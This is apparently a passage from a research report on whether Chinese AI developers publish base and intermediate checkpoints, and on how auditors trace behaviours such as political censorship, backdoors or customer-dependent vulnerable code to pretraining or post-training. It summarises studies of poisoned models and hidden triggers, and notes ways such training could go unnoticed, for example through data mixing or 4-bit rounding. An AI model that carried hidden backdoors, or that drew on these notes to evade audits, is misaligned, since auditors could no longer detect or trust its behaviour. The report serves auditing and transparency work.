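| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | Sep 2023 | 13B | 11 from the 7B model's pretraining |
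| Skywork-13B (Kunlun) | Oct 2023 | 13B | Several from pretraining |
| InternLM2 (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Jan 2024 | 20B | One from late pretraining, one from after SFT |
| MiniCPM (ModelBest and Tsinghua University) | Feb 2024 | 2.4B | A series from pretraining |

Baichuan's checkpoints are about 220 billion tokens apart in a run of 2.6 trillion, so an auditor can tell when a behaviour appeared to within roughly 8% of pretraining. Kunlun also published about 150 billion tokens of Skywork's training text. Outsiders who find something odd in the model can search that text for a cause, which is almost never possible with other Chinese models.

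InternLM2 is the closest early counterpart to Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, but its checkpoint names are misleading. "InternLM2-Base" is the earlier checkpoint. The one named "InternLM2" was trained further, for a short stage on selected data, which makes it the base model in the sense used here. The laboratory also published the chat model both before and after RL.

MiniCPM's developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end, when they also mixed in instruction examples. A checkpoint from the constant phase therefore shows the model before it was trained on those examples. StepFun's base from before mid-training appears to do much the same.

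### Counting the flagships

These four families are in this section because they published intermediate checkpoints, so including them in a yearly count would make the early years look more open than they were. The count covers only the developers in the earlier sections and may miss some of their less prominent models. A flagship is the largest general language model in a new generation, if it has public chat weights and at least 60 billion parameters. A generation is new if the developer pretrained it from scratch or at least doubled the pretraining of an older base. K2.5 barely qualifies as a new generation. DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2 had much less new pretraining and count as updates.

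| Year | Flagships | Base published | No known base | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2: DeepSeek LLM, Qwen-72B | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5: DeepSeek V2 and V3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Hunyuan-Large | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 12 | 6: Hunyuan-A13B, ERNIE 4.5, dots.llm1, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, MiMo-V2-Flash | 5: MiniMax-Text-01, Qwen3, Qwen3-Next, LongCat-Flash, MiniMax M2 | 1: Ling-1T |
| 2026 | 12 | 2: Step-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek V4 | 5: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 | 5: Qwen3.5, MiMo-V2.5, Hy4, MiniMax M3, LongCat-2.5 |

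The evidence for a decline after 2024 is stronger than the evidence for a further decline after 2025. Excluding unclear cases, developers published a base for all 7 flagships in the first two years and for 8 of 18 in the last two. Randomly shuffling those 25 outcomes would give all seven early flagships a base about 1% of the time. The same test comparing 2025 with 2026 gives about 28%, so chance could easily explain that difference. If all five unclear models from 2026 had public bases, that year's share would be 7 of 12, or 58%, no lower than in 2025.

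Even the 1% overstates the evidence, because the test treats every model as a separate decision. Three companies made all seven flagships from 2023 and 2024, and a company that publishes one base is likely to publish the next. The later shares are also lower because of new entrants, without any company having changed its policy, since MiniMax and Meituan have no known base for any flagship in the table.

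Comparing each developer with its own past avoids that last problem. DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot and Zhipu each published a base checkpoint with an earlier flagship model, but none is known to have published one for its latest. No developer in the table has clearly made the opposite change. This comparison is better evidence of a decline than the yearly totals, although for DeepSeek it rests on a single model released only a few months ago.

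### Two developers that don't fit

DeepSeek published both V4 base models in April 2026, on the same day as the chat models. Moonshot and Zhipu had already stopped publishing their base models. V4-Pro-Base is larger than Moonshot's K2-Base and more than four times the size of Zhipu's GLM-4.5 base. DeepSeek was therefore not part of any industry-wide decision in early 2026 to keep large base models private.

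Xiaomi has become more open by some measures. It kept V2-Pro closed, then released the weights of V2.5-Pro, probably with a base checkpoint, and then published V2.6 at its RL stage along with some of the training environments. But it has not published an SFT checkpoint for any large model, although it did for the smaller MiMo-7B.

The count also leaves out models whose chat weights are private. Alibaba kept its Max models closed until August 2026, so a Max model in 2024 could not have lowered that year's share. When Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T without a known base, it added a failure to the 2026 row, even though auditors can now examine a model that the company would once have kept private. Baidu has moved in the opposite direction. It released ERNIE 4.5 with a base, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, published in the magazine Nanfengchuang,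 so ERNIE 5.0 doesn't appear in the table.

### Small models and updates

Developers kept publishing base checkpoints for small models longer than for large ones. Qwen withheld the base of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 but published the bases of six smaller Qwen3 models, and Xiaomi, Ant Group and ByteDance released unusual checkpoints of small models in 2025. Releases of small bases may now be declining too, since no base has been found for Qwen3.6 or the small Qwen3.8. That may be only one company's choice, but Qwen's small models matter more than any other developer's because so many researchers build on them.

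Developers have rarely published new base checkpoints with updates in any year. The exceptions are DeepSeek's V3.1 and probably V3.2. Developers now issue more updates, so counting every release would exaggerate the decline. Moonshot followed K2.5 with K2.6 and K2.7 Code, and Zhipu followed GLM-5 with three more versions, all in 2026.

Unlike base models, intermediate checkpoints have shifted toward later stages of training. Most of the early ones came from pretraining. In 2025, Xiaohongshu and Ant released new pretraining series, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi also released checkpoints that isolate the effect of RL. The two clearest examples from 2026 are StepFun's mid-training checkpoint and Xiaomi's V2.6-Pro-RL. Auditors can now study late training better than they could in 2023, but no 2026 release lets them follow a model through its first trillions of tokens.

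### Why withhold a base?

Developers have said very little about their reasons. Moonshot and Zhipu gave none when they stopped, and Qwen did not answer the users who asked. Developers' own documents support only one explanation, that an update may reuse an old base, as DeepSeek's early 2025 updates reused V3-Base. This explains most updates but none of the flagships in the "no known base" column.

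Outside commentators offer the other explanations, and the most common is competition. A rival can fine-tune a base model into its own product without first undoing the original developer's post-training. A base model also helps anyone who wants to copy that post-training, since the method in *On-Policy Delta Distillation* needs the teacher's base model as well as the teacher.

Two facts weaken competition as an explanation for why companies withhold their strongest bases and release weaker ones. First, Cursor built its coding model by continuing the pretraining of K2.5, which has no public base, so a well-funded rival can manage without one. Second, the most immediate competitors to a developer's paid service are companies that host the same model, and they need only the chat weights to do so. In January 2026, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which both publish bases, had 31.1% and 27.2% of the open-model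 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*).

Safety is another possible reason for withholding base models. A base model has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, unless its pretraining data happened to include refusals. However, anyone with the chat weights can remove most refusals by fine-tuning, so publishing the base adds less risk than it might seem to. In these records, only Moonshot has withheld a checkpoint on safety grounds, and that was a finished version of K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking skills. Moonshot has not given safety as a reason for withholding K3's base.

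Publishing checkpoints also takes storage and work. At two bytes per parameter, a base the size of K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, and ten checkpoints would take up 56. Someone also has to test the files, write a model card and answer questions. This is a fair reason not to publish a long pretraining series of a giant model, though DeepSeek found a cheap solution in 2023 by making downloaders pay for the transfer. But it is a weak reason to withhold a single base that the developer has already evaluated, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-Base or either of Qwen's two missing Qwen3 bases.

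Low demand may make even that small effort seem pointless. In May 2026, K2-Base and V4-Flash-Base each had less than 1% as many Hugging Face downloads as the corresponding chat model. Small bases are far more popular, and MiMo-7B-Base had more downloads than the finished model. A company that published only what people used would release small bases but not large ones, which is close to what Qwen did with Qwen3. A company protecting its best models from rivals could make the same choice, so the releases alone don't reveal the motive.

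### Why publish one?

Developers have become more open about why they publish these checkpoints. They mainly cite research, as Ant, ByteDance and Moonshot did for their 2025 releases.

Developers also have a commercial reason to publish base checkpoints. When other people build on a company's model, they write software for it, learn how it behaves and tend to choose its successor. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open models and counted their derivatives, meaning fine-tuned and adapted versions that others had uploaded to Hugging Face. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Nearly all of that was due to Qwen, whose own share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. Lambert and Brand identify Qwen2.5 as the turning point, and Qwen had published every base checkpoint for that generation.

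These figures don't show whether the base models caused the growth. Lambert and Brand identify a derivative's parent from a tag on its Hugging Face page, and they count derivatives of base and chat models together. Qwen2.5's range of seven sizes may also have contributed, since size has a large effect on adoption. Models under 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of all the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked.

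Events after April 2025 suggest that a flagship's base matters little for adoption. Qwen's share of derivatives kept rising even though the bases of the two largest Qwen3 models were not published. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, as many as the models of Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined. OpenAI released GPT-OSS 120B without a base, and it was still one of the two large models with the highest adoption for their size. A company that published bases only to attract users would have good reason to publish the small ones but little reason to publish the largest.

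### Licences that depend on a company's size

Developers can limit what large companies may do with a base model instead of withholding it. Moonshot released K2 under a modified MIT licence. If a product built on K2 has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month, its owner must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The condition extends to derivative works, so it also covers products fine-tuned from K2-Base.

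Baichuan 2's licence already had such terms, allowing free commercial use only by companies with fewer than a million daily users and excluding cloud providers. In October 2026, Brand and Lambert found that licences were generally becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary", and that DeepSeek's continued use of the plain MIT licence stood out.

Neither Moonshot nor Baichuan gave its base model stricter terms than its chat model, and DeepSeek put all four V4 checkpoints under the same licence. The licence conditions are aimed at large commercial users and don't stop an auditor from comparing checkpoints. If anything, they weaken the competitive case for withholding base models, since Moonshot could impose conditions on large rivals that used K2-Base and could have done the same with a K3 base.

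### The Ministry of Commerce proposal

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry proposed controls on sharing some AI technology abroad. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, anyone who exports a listed technology, including by licensing it for use abroad or transferring its ownership, has to register first.

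According to 荣, the proposal would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Separate rules would restrict models trained on what China classes as "important data" and ban the export of models trained on "core data".

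The first condition is a long way off for at least some current models. A standard estimate of the computation in pretraining is 6 × active parameters × tokens. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token and saw 45 trillion tokens, so

6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴,

about 4% of the threshold. Size and ranking are what would bring a model under the rules. 荣 lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as above 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro as below that but in the top ten.

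Open releases would get much lighter treatment. In answers to reporters, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) promised developers who open-source AI technology automatic licences, approved practically on filing, and said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The business news site Caixin (财新网) included both points in the summary of its report, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). For this reason, Brand and Lambert thought the alarmed reaction was overblown. They also noted that some observers expect Beijing to use the framework for stricter control later, while others think it is mainly meant to prevent sales like that of the Chinese start-up Manus to Meta, which the government blocked in April 2026.

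So far the proposal has not stopped large open releases. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the size threshold by as much as K3 does. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 23 October, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The companies had not confirmed this when *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) appeared two days later.

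The proposal is also unlikely to have caused the decline in published base checkpoints. 玉渊谭天 says drafting began in the first half of 2026, but Qwen withheld its two largest Qwen3 bases in April 2025, and Moonshot released K2.5 without a base in January 2026. The ministry consulted leading companies before October, which could have affected K3 and V4.1-Flash, but no evidence links the consultation to either model.

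Neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers distinguish base models from chat models. A base model has as many parameters as the chat model made from it, so K3's base would meet the size condition, as K3 does. The ranking condition is less clear, because leaderboards mostly test chat models. A base model under 2 trillion parameters might never appear on one, even if its chat model were in the top ten. The ministry would have to decide whether the two models count as the same technology.

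Whether a checkpoint is already public matters more in practice. The exemption should cover the V4 bases, which are public, but the exemption for K3's chat weights would not obviously extend to K3's unpublished base. Moonshot could still upload that base and receive an automatic licence. Lending it privately to a foreign auditor would probably be harder, because that would mean licensing restricted technology for use abroad, and the promised automatic approval for open-source releases would not apply.

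## What can be attributed with only a chat model, and what does a base model add?

With only a chat model, an auditor can show that a behaviour exists but not when in training it began. With the base model as well, the auditor can try to determine whether the behaviour began before or after the developer saved the base. Finding the behaviour in the base shows that it had begun by then, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that it began later, because it may be present in a form that the auditor's tests miss.

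Kimi K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash have no known public base model, so auditors have to work from the chat model and whatever substitutes they can find.

### What a chat model shows by itself

An auditor can find conditional behaviour by sending the same request twice with one detail changed. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) applies this method to political requests. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a request if the activity concerned China than if it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than other requests, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Since the rest of the request stays the same, the auditor can attribute the difference in responses to the changed detail without a base model.

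Such tests need plenty of prompts and more than one measure. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared questions that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party with matched questions about the West, such as Tiananmen Square with the Kent State shootings. A first screen with 8 prompts per condition suggested that many models treated the two differently. With 32 prompts per condition and 46 models, the difference remained mainly in a few Chinese models. Refusals also turned out to be a poor measure of censorship. In one family (apparently Qwen, the only one Frank tested across three generations), refusals fell from 25% to 0% while the answers leaned further towards the party's account.

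Frank also found the direction in four chat models' activations that separates politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones, and removed it while the models answered. Three of the four then gave accurate answers, so their weights must already have contained the facts, almost certainly from pretraining text. The tendency to withhold those facts could have come from mid-training, SFT, RL or a teacher model, and the finished weights contain no record of which.

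### Comparing successive chat versions

An auditor without a base model can compare a chat model with its predecessor. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this for two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using only their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed and then grouped the descriptions. In the other, a sparse autoencoder picked out features that were more common in one version's answers. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

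A result like this places the change between the two versions. How much the auditor can learn from that depends on how the developer made them. DeepSeek says it redid only the post-training for the final V4-Flash, so a difference between the preview and the final version must come from one of the two post-training runs. Each Qwen generation had its own pretraining, so the fall in refusals that Frank measured could reflect new pretraining text as well as new post-training.

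The comparison misses anything that both versions share, such as a backdoor inherited from the V4-Flash base. It can also miss a real difference that rarely affects the answers. Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on a version of Google's Gemma 2 fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method found the assumption. They later found that few of the prompts gave the assumption a chance to show, and that even on those it showed rarely and inconsistently.

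### Using a distant ancestor's base

The base model of a distant ancestor, such as K2-Base for Kimi K2.5, doesn't let an auditor separate later pretraining from post-training. It can still help the auditor find a behaviour if the behaviour's source was narrow and came late. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 test models, each fine-tuned on one subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and translated these averages into words. For the model trained on financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", even though the web texts had nothing to do with finance.

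They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each test model had been trained to do. It identified the broad aim for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, with ten times as many questions.

In those tests, the earlier checkpoint was the chat model before the researchers fine-tuned it. For five sets of false facts, they repeated the comparison using that chat model's base model as the earlier checkpoint. The difference then also included all of the original chat training, but the agent did about as well as before.

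This is encouraging for anyone who has only an old base, but the method has two weaknesses. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace, and the agents mostly failed when the fine-tuning text was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. Developers already mix their data for ordinary reasons, and one could do so to hide narrow training. Nobody has shown that the method works across a gap of trillions of tokens. Even a clear trace would only show what some of the training was about. To learn when that training happened, the auditor would still need a checkpoint from inside the gap.

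### Comparing with another developer's model

Comparing a chat model with another company's can show which of its behaviours are unusual. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and non-Chinese models. The Chinese models refused more often, and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that general differences in technology don't explain all of it. But two companies' models differ in training data, architecture and post-training, as well as in the laws their developers follow. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* cautions that these differences prevent such comparisons from isolating the effect of regulation. The same differences also prevent them from isolating the effect of a single stage of training.

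Researchers can also compare the activations of unrelated models, even though they can't subtract one model's weights from the other's. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns one list of features for two models at once. Each feature has a single strength for a given piece of text but two directions, one in each model's activations. The researchers made some features exclusive to each model and shared the rest, then trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

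Jiralerspong and Bricken labelled one of the features reserved for Qwen3-8B "CCP alignment". When they strengthened it, the model answered a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda. When they weakened it, the model answered more truthfully instead of refusing as usual. The feature had almost no effect in Llama, which had its own feature for American exceptionalism. The CCP feature appeared in every training run they tried, but narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only some. Most of the features unique to one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend the method for screening and make no claim about where the features came from.

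They found a CCP feature again when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Qwen's 8B base on answers from R1-0528, so the result may not be independent confirmation from a second Chinese developer. Both features could have come from the shared base, or each company could have added one in post-training. Qwen3-8B-Base is public, so an auditor could look for the feature there. If the base were not public, it would remain unclear which explanation was right.

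Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tune a trusted model, the anchor, until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts, in 518 groups of ten, and rank the groups by how much the activations still differ. The anchor learns the suspect's everyday behaviour from the ordinary prompts, but not one that appears only under a rare trigger, so the largest differences should be on prompts close to that trigger.

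In one test, the suspects were two Llama 2 models that competition organisers had poisoned so that a secret phrase would unlock harmful answers. The anchor was Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which comes from the same base but is not an ancestor of either suspect. Requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft ranked near the top. The method detected tampering with the refusals but could not recover the phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues add that two separately trained chat models will always differ somewhat on sensitive requests, so a weaker result would have been hard to interpret.

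### Making a chat model act like a base

The simplest way to get base-like behaviour from a chat model is to leave out the chat template, the marks at the start and end of each speaker's turn. The model then continues the text it receives, as a base model would. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests ways of getting Qwen3 chat models, including the 32B, to reveal facts that they usually suppress, and finds that leaving out the template helps. This is useful for the 32B because Qwen has withheld its base model. The technique shows that the chat model still has the facts, but not whether the suppression began in the training that produced the base model or in later training.

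Some users have gone further and trained a chat model on ordinary text to wear away its chat habits. The arithmetic shows why the result is no substitute for the base:

*W*(imitation) = *W*(base) + [*W*(chat) − *W*(base)] + new change.

Extra training would recover the base model only if it exactly cancelled the changes made by post-training, and an auditor can't check that without having the base model. If a behaviour survives the extra training, it may come from pretraining, or it may come from post-training and not have been removed. If the behaviour disappears, the extra training may have removed something learned in post-training or damaged something learned in pretraining.

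No published study seems to have tested this as an auditing method. Someone could test it on Qwen3-14B by measuring how closely the imitation matches the model's public base.

### Four possible results from a base and its chat model

With the real base model, the auditor runs the same tests on both the base and the chat model. To detect conditional behaviour, the auditor measures the gap between two conditions within each model, such as whether it writes worse code for certain customers than for others. A base model may write worse code than its chat model for everyone, but that difference isn't relevant here because it doesn't depend on the customer.

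| Gap in the base? | Gap in the chat model? | Valid inference | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The behaviour existed by the end of the base's training | Post-training had no part in it |
| No | Yes | Post-training made it show | Post-training taught it from nothing, or the developer intended it |
| Yes | No | Post-training stopped it from showing in these tests | It has gone from the weights |
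| No | No | These tests did not find it | The model does not have it |

These inferences assume that the published base is the chat model's real parent.

Even if both models have the gap, its size in each matters. Suppose the base model writes vulnerable code 2 percentage points more often for one customer than for others, and the chat model does so 15 points more often. The gap began before post-training, but most of it came later. An auditor who reported only that both models had the gap would leave out that increase.

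If only the chat model has the gap, it is reasonable to suspect post-training. But the finding is consistent with deliberate training, careless training, a side effect of training on something else, or behaviour learned from a teacher model with no public base. Post-training may also have brought out a behaviour that was already latent in the base.

A gap that appears only in the base model is the least alarming result for users, but it doesn't show that post-training removed the behaviour. When Frank edited the models' activations, censored facts reappeared, so the weights still contained them. A later developer who fine-tunes the chat model might bring back behaviour that post-training had only hidden.

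When neither model shows the gap, how much that result can be trusted depends on how reliable the tests are. Qwen's later chat models would pass a test that counted refusals, even though their answers had become more slanted. An auditor would also miss a backdoor whose trigger they never tried.

### Why a behaviour may not show in the base

A base model often continues a request instead of answering it, so the auditor has fewer usable answers to count. Suppose the chat model writes vulnerable code for 20% of requests from most customers and 25% of requests from one customer. With 1,000 prompts for each group, the standard error of the 5-point gap is about 1.9 points, so the gap is easy to distinguish from chance. If the base model returns usable code for only 300 prompts in each group, the standard error rises to about 3.4 points, and the auditor might well attribute the same 5-point gap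 to chance.

A base model may also contain part of the mechanism for a behaviour without showing the behaviour. The best evidence concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse. The corresponding base models did not refuse harmful requests, but those requests still moved their activations in the same direction, while harmless requests did not, much as in the chat models. Post-training seems to have linked refusal to a distinction the base models already made.

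*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) complicates this a little. It cites later work in which some base models refused some harmful instructions, so even the outward behaviour was not entirely absent. Its own experiments show that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that a direction taken from the base model has only limited effect in the chat model. Refusal in a chat model is therefore partly inherited and partly new, so a test result of "absent in the base, present in the chat model" is too simple.

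The first of three ways to test the base model more fairly is to give it text to continue instead of requests. For example, an auditor who wants a login function for a certain company can write the top of a code file, name the company in a comment, and let the base model continue the file.

Another is to compare probabilities, with a correction because post-training makes a model worse at predicting text in general. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on a mixture of web pages, books, code and papers. It was 9.86 for the base Llama 2 7B and 13.91 for the chat version. On average, then, the chat model's log-probability for a word is lower by ln(13.91/9.86), or about 0.34. A passage of 100 words would show a drop of about 34 even if post-training had done nothing to its subject. Subtracting the result for a comparison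 customer removes most of this:

shift = [log *p*(chat) − log *p*(base)] for customer A − [log *p*(chat) − log *p*(base)] for customer B,

where *p* is the probability that each model gives to the same piece of vulnerable code. A positive shift means that post-training made the code more likely for A than for B.

The most direct test is for the auditor to post-train the base again on plain instruction data unrelated to security or to particular customers, then run the original prompts. If the gap appears, it was probably latent in the base, and any chat training might have brought it out. If it doesn't, the developer's own post-training becomes a much more likely cause. None of the substitutes for a base allows this experiment. A university group could afford it with an 8B model, but few outsiders could afford it with V4-Pro-Base, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

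### When the base has already seen chat data

Mid-training makes it less useful to know whether a pattern was introduced before or after the base model. A developer might have 100,000 example answers in which code for certain customers is slightly worse. If the developer uses them for SFT, the base will lack the pattern and the auditor will attribute it to post-training. If the developer uses them in mid-training instead, the base will have the pattern and the auditor may attribute it to web text. The data and the resulting chat model could be almost the same in both cases, with the only difference being when the developer saved the base checkpoint.

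A behaviour found in the base model therefore cannot come only from post-training, but the model did not necessarily learn it from the open web. This matters for releases such as Qwen3.5, whose public base models appear to have been trained on some chat-format text.

Absence is slightly more informative in a base model that has seen instruction examples than in one trained only on ordinary text. Such a model follows requests better, so more of its answers are usable and a real gap is more likely to show. This makes the test more reliable, but the auditor is somewhat less certain what kind of data a positive result points to.

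### Political censorship in base and chat models

Political bias is the conditional behaviour that researchers have compared most directly across base and chat versions of Chinese models. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tests geopolitical bias in seven base-chat pairs, including the Chinese models Qwen, GLM, Baichuan and 01.AI's Yi. On its scale of favourability towards China, zero is neutral. Qwen's base model scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and its chat model scored +2.91.

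Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The spread of their scores was 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points before post-training and 7.7 to 33.6 after. Qwen's base model complied with 99.8% of the questions, so its neutral score wasn't due to rambling. It could still have been guessing, since random answers would also produce a neutral score.

GLM-4 was the exception. Its base had a spread of 19.9 points and leaned against China, at −1.47, and post-training reduced the spread to 3.8. Instruction examples in its pretraining might explain why its base differed so much from the others, but the results don't establish that. They also don't show that Chinese post-training always makes a model favour China. Of the four Chinese chat models, only Qwen's clearly favoured China, while GLM scored −0.10, Baichuan +0.17 and Yi −0.72.

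For Qwen, the numbers support the claim that this bias appeared in post-training. Attributing it to "humans", as the title does, is a stronger claim. Post-training includes example answers, reward models and often the output of other models, and comparing the base and chat models can't separate their effects. A teacher model could have passed on the bias, for example, though *R1dacted* (2025) reports that R1's censorship carried over only imperfectly to models distilled from it. Pretraining can also introduce a political slant, since state media make up part of the Chinese-language web, and a base model that is neutral on one test may not be neutral on another.

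Haselhorst and colleagues reached a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B without asking the model to answer anything, which avoids the problem of base models rambling or guessing. They used the base model as the anchor and fine-tuned it to match the chat model on ordinary prompts. Of the 518 groups, the one on politically sensitive Chinese topics then differed most, at 4.3 or 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, depending on the measure. The same group scored only 1.8 or 0.9 for an early 7B model from DeepSeek, and a score of about 1.6 marks the top 5%. As a control, they repeated the test with the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The Chinese topics scored below average there, so chat tuning in general doesn't produce the effect.

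This is good evidence that something specific happened in Qwen2.5's post-training. Haselhorst and colleagues do not call it deliberate, because comparing the base and chat models can't distinguish a behaviour the developer installed from any other effect of post-training. The signal was also much weaker than for the backdoors they tested.

The blog post *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* reports that the base model of the newer Qwen3.5-9B describes banned topics accurately when it continues plain text, while the chat model censors them. This fits the pattern in earlier Qwen models, though a blog post is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons.

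### Looking for features that only the chat model has

The censorship studies began with a suspicion about China, but an auditor can also search without one by training a crosscoder on the base and chat models and looking for features that exist only in the chat model. Early crosscoders appeared to find many such features, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that most had been wrongly classified as exclusive to the chat model.

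The study's first crosscoder, trained on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, produced 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model because their base directions had almost zero length. This was usually caused by the training method, which penalised the length of each feature's base and chat directions. If a feature was present but weak in the base, the penalty could shrink its base direction to nothing. In other cases, the crosscoder described the same concept in the base with a different combination of features. An auditor relying on this crosscoder would have wrongly listed most of the 3,176 features as new.

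Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder without this penalty, which instead kept only the strongest features for each batch of text. Nearly all of its chat-only features passed their checks. Some were easy to interpret, such as features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

The researchers measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the crosscoders had captured. They took the base model's activations halfway through the network, added the differences a crosscoder had learned, and fed the result into the rest of the chat model. This closed 59% of the gap between the predictions made with unaltered base activations and those of the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, where the two models differ most, it closed 78%. Much of what post-training changed therefore lies outside the crosscoder's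 features, so an auditor who found nothing suspicious among them would have examined only part of the change.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens. This may be why leaving out the template helps reveal what Qwen3 suppresses. It also means that an auditor who runs both models on plain web text could miss much of the difference between them.

Minder and colleagues could not tell whether chat tuning had created a feature or had only changed which text an existing feature responded to, and better training doesn't remove this limit. It is the same problem as latent behaviour, but in the network's internal features. Their results also come from one layer of a small model, and the Chinese flagship models are hundreds of times larger.

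### How number formats hide or invent changes

Subtracting base weights from chat weights works best if the developer stored both in the same number format. DeepSeek stores V4's base weights mainly in an 8-bit format, but many of the chat model's weights in a 4-bit one. Four bits allow only 16 codes, which in a common 4-bit format stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. The weights are grouped into small blocks, and the software multiplies each code's value by a scale for its block.

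In a block with a scale of 1/128, the software stores a weight of 0.0085 by dividing it by the scale, which gives 1.09, and rounding to the nearest available value, 1. The file then holds 1 × 1/128, or 0.0078. A weight of 0.0095 gives 1.22, which also rounds to 1. An 8-bit format has more available values and, with the same scale, stores the two weights as different values.

| Weight before rounding | Stored in 8 bits | Stored in 4 bits |
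|---|---|---|
| 0.0085 | 0.0088 | 0.0078 |
| 0.0095 | 0.0098 | 0.0078 |

If post-training raised a weight from 0.0085 to 0.0095, two 4-bit files would show no change. With an 8-bit base and a 4-bit chat model, the auditor would compute 0.0078 − 0.0088 = −0.0010, a fall of the same size as the actual rise. If post-training left a weight unchanged at 0.0095, subtracting the same two files would still show a fall of 0.0020.

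Rounding can also exaggerate a change. In this block, the boundary between the codes for 1 and 1.5 is at about 0.00977. A weight that moved from 0.0097 to 0.0098 would jump from 0.0078 to 0.0117 in a 4-bit file, about 39 times the real change.

The auditor can reduce the problem by rounding the base to four bits with the same method and scales before subtracting. Weights that post-training didn't change then cancel out, although changes as small as the one from 0.0085 to 0.0095 are still lost. The rounded base is also a useful control for tests of behaviour. If it writes weaker code for some customers and the 8-bit base does not, the cause is rounding rather than post-training.

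Testing the chat model's outputs can still reveal a behaviour after rounding, because people run the rounded weights. For models such as V4, comparing outputs is therefore safer than subtracting weights.

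## What do RL-only and intermediate checkpoints add?

An RL-only checkpoint isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and intermediate pretraining checkpoints help an auditor work out when a behaviour in the base model first appeared. Neither kind of checkpoint identifies the data or reward that caused a behaviour.

### What changes between V3-Base and R1-Zero

Every difference between V3-Base and R1-Zero comes from a single RL run. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), that run used problems in mathematics, code and logic, with no example answers, no reward model of human preferences and no safety training. If R1-Zero does something that V3-Base does not, an auditor can rule out those last three as the cause.

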